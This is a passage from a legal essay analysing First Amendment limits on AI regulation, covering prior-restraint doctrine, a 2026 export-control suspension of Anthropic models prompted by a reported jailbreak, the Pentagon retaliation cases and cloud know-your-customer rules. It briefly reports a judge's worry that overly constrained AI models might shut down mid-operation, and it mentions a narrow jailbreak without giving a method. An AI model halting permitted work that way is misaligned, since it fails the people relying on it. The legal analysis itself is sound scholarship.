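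Harm from bad advice is a direct effect of speech. A man who takes a dangerous dose because a chatbot recommended it has understood the answer and trusted it. O'Connor's example of psychological damage from films clearly covers him, as it does someone whom a chatbot encourages to harm himself. Harm from weapons instructions is also a direct effect. The state may have compelling reasons to prevent these harms, but it can't treat them as secondary effects.

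### What the doctrine adds to O'Brien

A rule on the power grid or cyberattacks can usually avoid mentioning content, so a state could defend it under *O'Brien* without *Renton*. *Renton* lets a state use the content of speech as a proxy for a problem that accompanies it. This matters for few deployment rules, because it helps only when the harm does not depend on listeners and the state cannot describe the harm without describing the speech.

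*Renton* also helps a state whose legislators had mixed motives. The Ninth Circuit had held that Renton's ordinance would fail if restricting the films was even "a motivating factor". Rehnquist rejected that test and looked at the city's main concern, citing *O'Brien*, which held that some legislators' motives are not grounds for striking down a law. A state could use his reading to answer a developer who relies on Warren's phrase "in some measure", but it would still have to show that its main concern was something other than what people read.

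The lenient evidence standard would help states less with AI models than with adult businesses. Illinois could rely on California's incident reports, as Renton relied on Seattle's findings. But the four justices in the Erie case thought it reasonable to expect similar clubs to cause similar problems, and nobody can assume that about two AI models with different abilities and safeguards. Developers also have more money and data than most adult bookshops, so they would probably satisfy O'Connor's second step and make the state produce its own evidence.

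Relying on the doctrine can also undermine the argument that a deployment rule regulates conduct. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in the Erie case, objected that the lead opinion had confused incidental burdens on speech, which come from rules on conduct, with secondary effects, which are consequences of speech. A state that says its deployment rule targets the secondary effects of a model's answers concedes that it chose its target by looking at speech. That concession would be unwise if the state could plausibly argue that the rule regulates only electricity or commands to computers.

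### Moving a cinema and withholding a model

Even for a true secondary effect, *Renton* is a poor precedent for keeping a model off the market. Rehnquist began his analysis by noting that the city had restricted where adult cinemas could open but had not banned them. In *Schad v. Mount Ephraim* (1981), the Court had struck down a town-wide ban on live entertainment, including nude dancing.

The Erie decision is the state's best answer, because the city did forbid totally nude dancing everywhere in public. But the four justices who relied on secondary effects denied that this was a total ban, reasoning that the dancers could give nearly the same performance in pasties and a G-string. A state might similarly argue that people can use other models while one is off the market. Stevens answered this kind of argument by saying that banning a book is a total ban even if similar books are available.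 If a model's answers are protected, his reply seems right, because users lose every answer the withheld model would have given, including the harmless ones. Withholding the model also fails Kennedy's condition, because the state prevents the secondary effects by preventing the speech.

*Renton* gives more support to rules that change where or how a model operates. For example, a state could let anyone talk to a new model but forbid its developer from letting it act on other people's computers without their owners' permission. Users would still get their answers, and the rule would directly address the danger of attacks. The state could also defend the rule under *O'Brien*, which would not require comparing a chatbot to an adult cinema.

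## Licences and orders that keep a model from the public

An order that takes an AI model off the market may be a prior restraint, which forbids expression before it occurs, if officials act because of what the model tells people. Such an order is like recalling a field guide because it calls a deadly mushroom edible, which a safety agency almost certainly may not do. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after trusting an encyclopedia sued its publisher, and the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's contents as a defective product. If officials act because the model can break into networks by itself, the order is more like recalling a children's book because its ink contains lead. An agency may do that, although the field guide might hurt more people.

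### Why courts distrust orders that come before publication

In 1927, Minnesota officials used a nuisance law to shut down the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis newspaper that accused the police of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court reversed, five to four, in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). The state could prosecute the publisher for libel afterwards but could not silence him in advance, except in extreme cases, such as to stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. Forty years later, the Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not overcome the "heavy presumption" against prior restraints.

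A jury that tries a publisher after publication can look at the actual words and the harm that followed, while a censor has to guess what harm they might do. The public will blame the censor for approving something harmful but will hardly notice if he blocks something harmless, and an AI regulator would have the same incentive to block too much. But punishment after release works less well for models than for newspapers. A developer that publishes its weights can't get them back, and if the model helps cause an epidemic, a fine is little use. This argument for acting early is much weaker when the model stays on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off within hours.

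Some orders stop speech without being prior restraints. In *Arcara*, the Court said in a footnote that closing the Kenmore bookshop was not a prior restraint, because the owners could sell the same books elsewhere and no official had judged any book in advance. A city that closed a data centre for breaking the fire code could make the same argument. That argument is harder to make for an order that bars a particular model because of what testers found in it, since the developer can't offer that model anywhere.

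The closest precedent for restricting the publication of dangerous technical knowledge is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The journalist Howard Morland had worked out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works from interviews and unclassified sources, and the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish his article. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons even if a private citizen discovers it. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he blocked publication because he thought it could help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear annihilation.

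No higher court reviewed his reasoning, because the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information while the appeal was pending. The magazine ran the article that November. *Progressive* shows that a judge may allow a prior restraint when the feared harm is big enough, but one trial judge's preliminary ruling is weak authority. Warren could also read the whole article before deciding, whereas a judge asked to restrain a model would have to rely on samples, because nobody can read everything it might write. The order would also block billions of harmless answers along with the dangerous ones.

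### Permits, film censors and newspaper racks

Mark and Scher distinguish classic prior restraints from administrative ones. A classic restraint forbids particular speech because of its content, as Minnesota did. An administrative one requires people to get a permit before they act, as marchers do before a parade. Courts will often accept a permit requirement if it limits officials' discretion. A licence to deploy a model looks more like the parade permit, but film censorship was also a permit system, so the form of a rule doesn't determine how courts will treat it.

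Ronald Freedman tested Maryland's system by showing a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that they would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the system could delay lawful films for too long. It required three safeguards:

- the censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove there that the film is unprotected;
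- any restraint before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the status quo;
- the court must decide promptly.

The Court requires fewer procedural safeguards for permit rules that don't depend on content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), campaigners for legal marijuana challenged a rule requiring a permit for events of more than 50 people in Chicago parks. The Court upheld the rule unanimously. Officials could refuse a permit only for listed reasons, such as a clash with another event or unpaid damage from an earlier one. They had to explain a refusal and normally had to decide within 14 days, or 28 with an extension. The city didn't have to go to court each time it refused a permit.

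A licence that leaves officials free to refuse for any reason is dangerous even if they have never abused it. Lakewood, Ohio, let its mayor refuse yearly permits for newspaper racks on public property, or grant them on any terms he thought necessary and reasonable. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court let a newspaper challenge the ordinance without first applying for a permit. An editor who needs the mayor's approval every year may soften his coverage of the mayor, and a court would have no evidence that he had done so.

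Justice William Brennan limited this rule to licences with a close enough link to expression, or to conduct commonly associated with it, to create a real threat of censorship. A building permit usually falls outside the rule because everyone who builds needs one, and a newspaper that gets one for its new offices doesn't have to reapply each year.

By that test, a licence to draw electricity is like a building permit. A licence to deploy language models is closer to the newspaper racks, because a few companies would have to apply every few months for products that people use to read and write. A training licence falls between the two. The regulator would decide well before anyone reads the model's output, but the same few companies would apply repeatedly, and their executives would have a reason to avoid criticising the government when journalists asked about it. A developer could therefore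 make a respectable argument under *Lakewood* even if a court held that training itself is not speech. The legislature can answer that argument by writing clear standards, which it should do anyway.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

The export controls that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had almost none of these safeguards. Anthropic announced the models on June 9. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reportedly found a jailbreak, a way to bypass the models' built-in restrictions. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it and that the letter followed within about 24 hours.

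The two sides disagree about what the researchers found. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

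The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It required a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing them.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyses the text, which Bloomberg published four days later. In the letter, Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China, but it restricted users from every foreign country and never said what those uses were. It also cited a provision of the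 Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Cassidy's *Export Regulations in Action* (2026) names a different section of the export regulations, but the Harvard account is probably more reliable because it is based on the letter itself.

It is doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But Fable's users receive only its answers, not its weights or code. Export officials have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and the regulations exclude releases of object code from this kind of export. The government could reply that users can "distil" a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard essay points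 out that a skilled programmer can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from object code, and the regulations still exclude object code. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

Commerce began easing its block on June 26 with a second letter, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The letter let listed American companies and agencies use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The department withdrew the controls on June 30. According to DW, it did so after Anthropic agreed to conditions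 that included proactively detecting and dealing with security problems. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as referring to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that controlled technology reaches the wrong people.

Critics quoted in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* called the controls a prior restraint based on speculation, and EFF, a digital rights group, compared them to the encryption controls of the 1990s. The comparison works well for procedure. In the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, the court objected to the encryption licence because officials had unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no judicial review of their decisions. The June letter had no published standard or deadline either, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts export decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review. Lutnick's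 power to edit a list of approved users is broader than the Lakewood mayor's power over newspaper racks.

It is less clear whether the letter restrained speech at all. The government objected to a hacking ability, not to anyone's opinions, and foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights that an American court would enforce. But American users do have such rights, and for 18 days they could not get answers from the models. The alleged danger also seems to have consisted partly of text describing software flaws. A court that took readers' interests seriously would have had trouble treating the letter as a simple product recall.

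### Legion's lawsuit and the older export cases

No court got that far. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued on June 23 in Washington. Its platform ran on Fable, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its complaint that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The company wanted the court to set aside the directive and planned to seek an order blocking it in the meantime.

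MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) lists Legion's claims that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine. None of these is a direct First Amendment claim. The closest Legion came was to argue that Fable and its answers are "informational materials" under the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict imports or exports of such materials, including books and films.

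In 2020, two federal judges relied on the Berman Amendment to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. But the amendment limits only the emergency powers statute, and in this case Commerce had cited the export statute, which has no such limit. Legion's argument would have mattered only if the government had fallen back on emergency powers. The export rules do have an exception for published software, which is a plausible defence for Anthropic, according to the Harvard essay.

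Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. One of Legion's lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question is still open, and a court is unlikely to answer it while an order lasting only 18 days is in force.

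If another developer raises the First Amendment directly, the government will cite *United States v. Chi Mak* (2012). Mak, an engineer at a naval contractor, supplied technical data on warships to his brother. In 2005, FBI agents arrested the brother at Los Angeles airport on his way to China with the data on an encrypted disc. Mak argued that the arms export rules violated the First Amendment, but the Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction. It held that the rules are content-neutral because they define technical data by its function, not its viewpoint, and that they easily survive intermediate scrutiny, partly because they exclude information already in the public domain.

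Two facts limit how much *Chi Mak* helps the government. The court decided it three years before *Reed*, in which the Supreme Court warned that defining speech by its function can be a way of regulating content. Mak was also secretly sending military data to a foreign power, whereas Anthropic was selling a public service. The Fifth Circuit's 2016 decision in an earlier *Defense Distributed* case is more relevant because it involved files meant for the public. The State Department had told the company to get approval before posting its gun files online. Two judges refused to block the department while the case continued because they gave great weight to national security, but they did not decide the First Amendment question. The third judge dissented and called the requirement a prior restraint. A court could also refuse a developer quick relief from an export order, and a few months' delay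 might do most of the harm if the model is new.

### When an official's motive defeats the conduct label

Under *O'Brien*, judges may not strike down an otherwise valid statute because some legislators had bad motives. That rule makes sense for a law that has hundreds of authors and applies to everyone, but much less for a letter that one official sends to one company. An official who punishes someone for protected speech violates the First Amendment, even if the punishment is something he could lawfully do for another reason, such as ending a contract. Typically, the company must show that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, and the official can still win by proving that he would have done the same anyway.

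Anthropic brought such claims in a different dispute. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and said so publicly. On February 27, 2026, the president ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic explains in its brief (2026) that it had to challenge the designation in two courts because the department had used two statutes.

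Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, writing in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the undisputed record showed unlawful retaliation. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had first claimed that Anthropic could tamper with its models after delivery, but later backed away from this. It also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company with an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

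The officials' behaviour also contradicted their stated fear. Days before the ban, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Just after the ban, his department was still negotiating a contract with Anthropic. Lin accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers, but the department had also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

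Less than a month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The New York Post's *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas thought it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the ruling supports limits on contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work, a narrower ban than the one Lin described. Anthropic said it disagreed and might ask the full court to review the decision.

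Both decisions can stand for now because they concern different statutes, but the judges interpret the dispute differently. Katsas saw the government as reacting to what Anthropic refused to supply, which is conduct, while Lin saw it as reacting to what Anthropic said about the refusal. Lin's view seems to explain the broadest measures better, because a fear that a model will fail in battle is no reason to stop a contractor from using it for payroll. The appeals court's ruling still shows how much weight a security rationale can carry when a company's statements are hard to separate from its terms of sale.

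A developer could use the same evidence against an export order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the June letter. Both facts would support a claim of retaliation. The reported jailbreak would support the government's defence that it would have acted anyway. Without a trial, it is impossible to say which side would have won.

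### Requests that a developer can't easily refuse

Officials may be able to keep a model from the public without issuing an order. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use threats to get a private company to punish or suppress speech on their behalf. To distinguish persuasion from threats, courts look at the official's tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned any consequences.

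The Court relied on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent booksellers lists of "objectionable" books, and a policeman would then visit to ask what they had done about them. The commission couldn't ban anything, but the Court treated its notices as a system of prior restraint.

OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 illustrates the difficulty. If OpenAI held the model back because it was worried by its own test results, or because officials persuaded it that a slower release was wise, nobody's rights are at stake. If officials hinted that OpenAI would get a letter like Anthropic's, *Vullo* could apply. Officials might not have needed to hint, because any developer that received a polite request later that month would have known what had happened to Anthropic. On Sacks's account, the government had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable, and imposed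 export controls when Anthropic refused.

*Vullo* covers pressure to suppress speech, so a developer must show more than coercion. An official who threatens a developer over poorly guarded weights is enforcing a security standard, perhaps an unlawful one. If the threat is over a chatbot's answers on immigration, the official is using it to suppress speech, as the NRA accused Vullo of doing. If officials asked a developer to hold back a whole model, the outcome would again depend on whether they feared what the model does to computers or what it tells people. The company would also have to be willing to sue its regulator. A user could sue instead, but would have to prove that the government caused the delay.

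### A test-and-hold rule that could survive

A test-and-hold rule can work without a licence. SB 1047 would have let developers judge their own models and let the state sue them later if they judged wrongly. Prior-restraint doctrine is much less relevant to such a rule because no official has to approve anything. But a vague standard may lead a cautious company to hold back harmless models, and the rule might not stop a reckless company in time.

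If the legislature wants an agency to decide, it should first specify what the agency may consider. A standard of "unacceptable risk" would give officials nearly as much freedom as the Lakewood mayor had. A better standard would name a result, such as the model breaking into three of ten up-to-date test networks without human help, and let the developer release the model once its safeguards prevent that. Developers must also be able to meet the standard. Anthropic says no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule against releasing any model with a known jailbreak would in effect ban new models.

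Rasser proposes deadlines that come close to what the Court accepted in *Thomas*. A new agency would have 30 days to review each frontier model before release, and the review could run alongside the developer's own testing. If someone reported an acute danger in a model already in use, the agency would have 72 hours to check the report and could then issue a temporary order, followed by written findings within 30 days. The government would have the burden of proof, and any order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. The agency could also choose milder remedies than withdrawal, such as a patch or closer monitoring if the problem were a narrow jailbreak.

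The 72-hour order is the harder part to defend if a model's answers are protected. *Freedman* lets a censor preserve the status quo for a short time, which for an unreleased film means that nobody sees it. Once millions of people are using a model, an order to withdraw it changes the status quo. The agency should therefore have to show a judge some evidence within days and, where it can, switch off only the dangerous function.

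A right to appeal is not enough if the appeal takes a year. In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), the Supreme Court said that applicants for an adult business licence are entitled to a prompt court decision, not just a prompt hearing, but it trusted ordinary courts to decide promptly where the licence depends on objective criteria. Ordinary review, with the developer bringing the appeal, may be enough for a trigger based on hacking. For a trigger based on weapons knowledge, the legislature would be wise to follow *Freedman* fully and make the agency go to court and prove its case. The agency would still have to persuade the judge that the danger justified a prior restraint, and it could cite little except *Progressive*.

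Good procedure also protects an honest agency against claims of retaliation. If the agency gives every developer the same tests and publishes its reasons, with secret details in a sealed annex for the judge, a company that has criticised the government will find it hard to show that it was singled out. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. A developer that has said this publicly would find it awkward to argue that every such process is censorship, although its users, who made no such statement, could still argue it.

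## Customer identification for cloud computing

A developer can rent processors by the hour from a cloud company, so officials enforcing a rule on training may not know who is doing the training. A cloud identity rule requires cloud companies to verify and record who their customers are. It is easy to describe as a regulation of conduct because it does not ration computing power as an input to speech or forbid anyone to train a model. The main objection is about privacy, because some customers are political or religious groups and the records may show who belongs to them and who funds them.

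### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The most detailed American version is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It covers companies that rent out computers on which customers can install their own software. The department estimated that between 25 and 1,837 American companies would have to comply, depending on how many resellers it counted.

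A provider would first have to find out whether each new customer is a "United States person". The term covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone located in the country, so a Chinese student in Ohio counts as one. If the customer is an organisation, the provider would also have to check the status of its beneficial owners, the individuals who own at least 25% of it or exercise substantial control over it. The provider would then have to verify the identities of any customers or owners who are not United States persons.

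The provider would record each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number and means of payment, including any credit card or cryptocurrency wallet number. It would also log the IP address and time of every visit to the account. It would have to keep these records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account, and limit access to employees who need them.

The provider would keep most of these records. Each year it would certify to the department how its checks work and how many foreign accounts it had failed to verify, but the certification form does not require a list of customers.

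A provider would have 15 days to report a transaction if it knew or had reason to know that a foreign customer might be training a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would include the customer's identity, payment details and login records, the estimated number of operations in the training run, its planned start and end dates, and how the customer protects its model weights.

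The department left the technical conditions for such a model to later rules and suggested that they might include a compute threshold. But its definition lists "disinformation or misinformation generation" among the dangerous abilities. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights group, pointed out that this would cover almost every model that can produce text or images. A trigger based on disinformation would also depend on the content of a model's output, which would greatly weaken the department's claim to be regulating only the sale of computing power.

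### From foreign customers to Chinese companies

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and the department does not appear to have finalized it since. By March 2025, President Trump had revoked the Biden order that called for the training reports. The identity checks stem from an earlier order, which Trump himself issued the day before he left office in 2021.

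Congress and the department have since concentrated on Chinese companies that rent chips they are not allowed to buy. On January 12, the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the export bureau control remote access as well as exports (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins). On July 30, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress. A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department (IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026)).

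The department acted without waiting for either bill. In January 2026 it made know-your-customer checks one condition of selling certain chips to China, requiring buyers to run them to prevent unauthorised remote use (Federal Register (2026)). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued in November, requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know that the centre will provide a lot of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires data centres and exporters to investigate who owns their customers.

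This rule took effect on November 19 and is open for public comment until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. That many would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule applies far below the threshold in the state laws. It also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

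A Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia cannot invoke the First Amendment, so the privacy objection to customer identification is much stronger against a rule that covers American customers, as SB 1047 would have. The objection could also apply to the 2024 proposal, which does not exempt an American association if someone who controls it lives abroad.

### Membership lists and donors' names

In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, for failing to register as an out-of-state corporation. A judge ordered it to hand over the names and addresses of all its members in Alabama, and fined it $100,000 when it produced other records but not the list. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Some members had lost their jobs or faced threats of violence after the public learned their names, so disclosure would probably drive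 people out of the organisation. Alabama said it needed the list to find out whether the NAACP was doing business in the state, but the NAACP had already admitted it was active there.

This case is awkward for the conduct argument because Alabama was enforcing an ordinary business law. A government can regulate something that isn't speech and still violate freedom of association by demanding certain information. But the freedom has limits. In 1928 the Court let New York require the Ku Klux Klan to file its membership list, and in 1958 it distinguished the Alabama case from that one because of the Klan's violence.

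The Court extended this protection to donors in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California made charities file a tax form naming their largest donors, typically those who had given more than $5,000 in a year. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year. The state promised to keep the forms confidential but accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them on its website.

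The Court voted six to three to strike down the requirement for every charity. It applied exacting scrutiny, under which a disclosure rule must have a substantial relation to a sufficiently important interest and be narrowly tailored to it, but need not be the least restrictive option. Preventing charity fraud was important enough, but California hardly ever used the forms to start an investigation, and it could have asked a particular charity for its donors' names once it had a reason to. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that many donors don't mind disclosure, and that a challenger should have to show that disclosure would deter its donors.

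In the most recent case, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, New Jersey's attorney general had issued a single subpoena to an anti-abortion pregnancy centre for its donors' names, addresses, phone numbers and employers. According to Religion Clause's *Supreme Court* (2026), the state wanted to ask a sample of donors whether they had mistakenly thought the centre provided abortions.

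The Court ruled unanimously for First Choice on April 29, 2026. It held that the subpoena injured First Choice as soon as the state issued it, because it would deter donors (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026)). First Choice could therefore sue in federal court without waiting for a state court to enforce the demand (Ropes & Gray, *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026)). But the Court did not decide whether the subpoena was unconstitutional. A group that feared exposure through its cloud records could use the decision to get into court early, but it would still have to prove its case.

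### An unsigned leaflet

Customers could also rely on the right to speak anonymously. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax in Westerville, Ohio, and the state fined her $100 because some of them didn't carry her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature, noting that the state could punish fraud and libel directly. In its comments on cloud identity checks, the International Center for Law & Economics connects this tradition of anonymous speech with the internet, but observes that courts are frustrated when they can't find lawbreakers.

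*McIntyre* probably helps cloud customers less than the donor cases do. Ohio required McIntyre to put her name on her leaflets, where every reader would see it. A cloud identity rule puts the customer's name in a company's files, so the customer can still publish a model anonymously. The Court also upheld Texas age checks that make adults identify themselves before they view protected material. But *McIntyre* would matter if the government made the customer files public, or if it used them to find out who had released a chatbot it disliked.

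### Bank records and book sales

The government would reply that renting processors is a commercial transaction and that banks have had to identify their customers for decades. Its best precedent is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks had to record who held each account, keep copies of most cheques over $100 and report cash transactions over $10,000. The American Civil Liberties Union, a bank customer, argued that its cheques would reveal its members and contributors.

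The Supreme Court upheld the rules, six to three, but did not resolve the ACLU's objections. It considered the objection to record-keeping premature, because the government had not asked for the ACLU's records and would need legal process to get them. It did not rule on the objection to the reports, because the ACLU had never said that it made cash transactions large enough to be reported. Justice Lewis Powell, who was in the majority, wrote separately that a significant extension of the reporting duty would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions", because people's finances can reveal their associations and beliefs.

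*California Bankers* therefore supports a duty to keep records much more strongly than a duty to send them to the government. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, a 2015 case about hotels, makes the same distinction under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches. The Court struck down a rule that let police inspect guest registers on demand, because hotels could not first seek review by a neutral decision-maker, but it left in place the duty to keep the registers.

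Customer records can raise free-speech concerns even when the transaction is commercial, as buying a book is. In *Tattered Cover v. City of Thornton* (2002), police investigating a drug laboratory wanted a Denver bookshop's record of an order that might have included two manuals on making drugs. Colorado's highest court refused to let them have it. Under the state constitution, the police had to show a compelling need at a hearing where the shop could object. A bill for processor time is less revealing because it doesn't show what a model will say, but the names and payments attached to it may reveal a lot more.

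### A drug company and a group of exiles

Suppose the government requires cloud companies to report foreign-controlled training runs above 10^23 operations. A Swiss drug company trains a protein-design model using twice that many. On 100 processors that each perform 10^15 operations a second, this takes about 23 days and, at $3 per processor-hour, costs around $167,000. An association of exiles in Virginia spends the same on a language model trained on newspapers that their home government has banned. The exiles' director lives in Istanbul, so the association counts as foreign-controlled.

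The cloud company sends the same information about both customers. The drug company may lose some commercial secrecy, but nobody will leave the company because its name is on a government list. The exiles have much more to fear. Several donors paid for the processors with their own cards, and the login records show roughly where the volunteers live. A foreign spy who stole the file could use it as a membership list, and volunteers' relatives at home might suffer. A court should apply exacting scrutiny to the exiles' claim, even though the rule doesn't mention politics and the two runs are the same size.

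Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would leave both customers far below it, since a training run that large would cost about $83 million at the same price. The rule would then cover few groups like the exiles, but it would also miss capable models trained with less compute. A high threshold also helps the government argue that the rule is narrowly tailored, because each report would concern the kind of run it wants to watch, whereas the forms California had collected were mostly useless.

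Confidential storage by the cloud company would protect both customers from routine government inspection. Under *Bonta*, a promise of confidentiality is not enough once the state holds the information, and a cloud company can lose files too. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that journalists and dissidents would be especially vulnerable, and wanted providers to destroy documents proving a customer is a United States person as soon as they had checked them. The trade association CCIA (2024) objected to collecting Americans' information at all under a rule about foreigners. Some checking of Americans seems unavoidable, because a provider can't identify foreign customers without asking everyone. Anthropic had no such information about its users in June 2026, when the export directive led it to shut off its models for everyone.

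If the government also needed a subpoena or court order to get the records, the exiles' case would look much more like the ACLU's in 1974. They could hardly object to the storage of records nobody had requested, but they could challenge a particular demand under *NAACP* if they knew about it. New Jersey sent its subpoena to First Choice, but the government would send this one to the cloud company, which might not want to fight it. Federal law generally doesn't require the government to tell customers that it has used a subpoena to get such records. A careful legislature would therefore require notice to the customer unless a judge ordered a delay.

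The government may already need legal process to get cloud customers' details. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that the proposed training reports would violate the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars cloud companies from giving those details to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. It had no such legal objection to companies keeping the records. Congress could amend the Act, unlike the First Amendment. The 2024 proposal would also have put pressure on the legal-process requirement by improving a provider's chances of an exemption from the identity checks if it voluntarily cooperated with investigators.

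The government's best defence of automatic reports is that a training run may be over in weeks, so it can't wait for a complaint as California could with charities. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, calls identity checks "ineffective at reducing abuse" on a large scale. If a court agreed, the reports would fail exacting scrutiny however urgent the problem. Even if it disagreed, the need for speed would justify reporting only the size and dates of the run and the name of the organisation running it. Officials don't need a donor's card number or a volunteer's login history to learn that a large run has begun, and could subpoena those later.

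## Scholarly criticism of the line between speech and conduct

The exiles in Virginia could have a good First Amendment claim against a rule on rented processors, even though nobody thinks renting a processor is speech. Legal scholars have argued for half a century that calling an activity "conduct" settles less of the legal question than lawyers expect. They disagree about what courts should ask instead, and some newer critics think the bigger problem is that courts treat too many business activities as speech.

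### The harm a state fears

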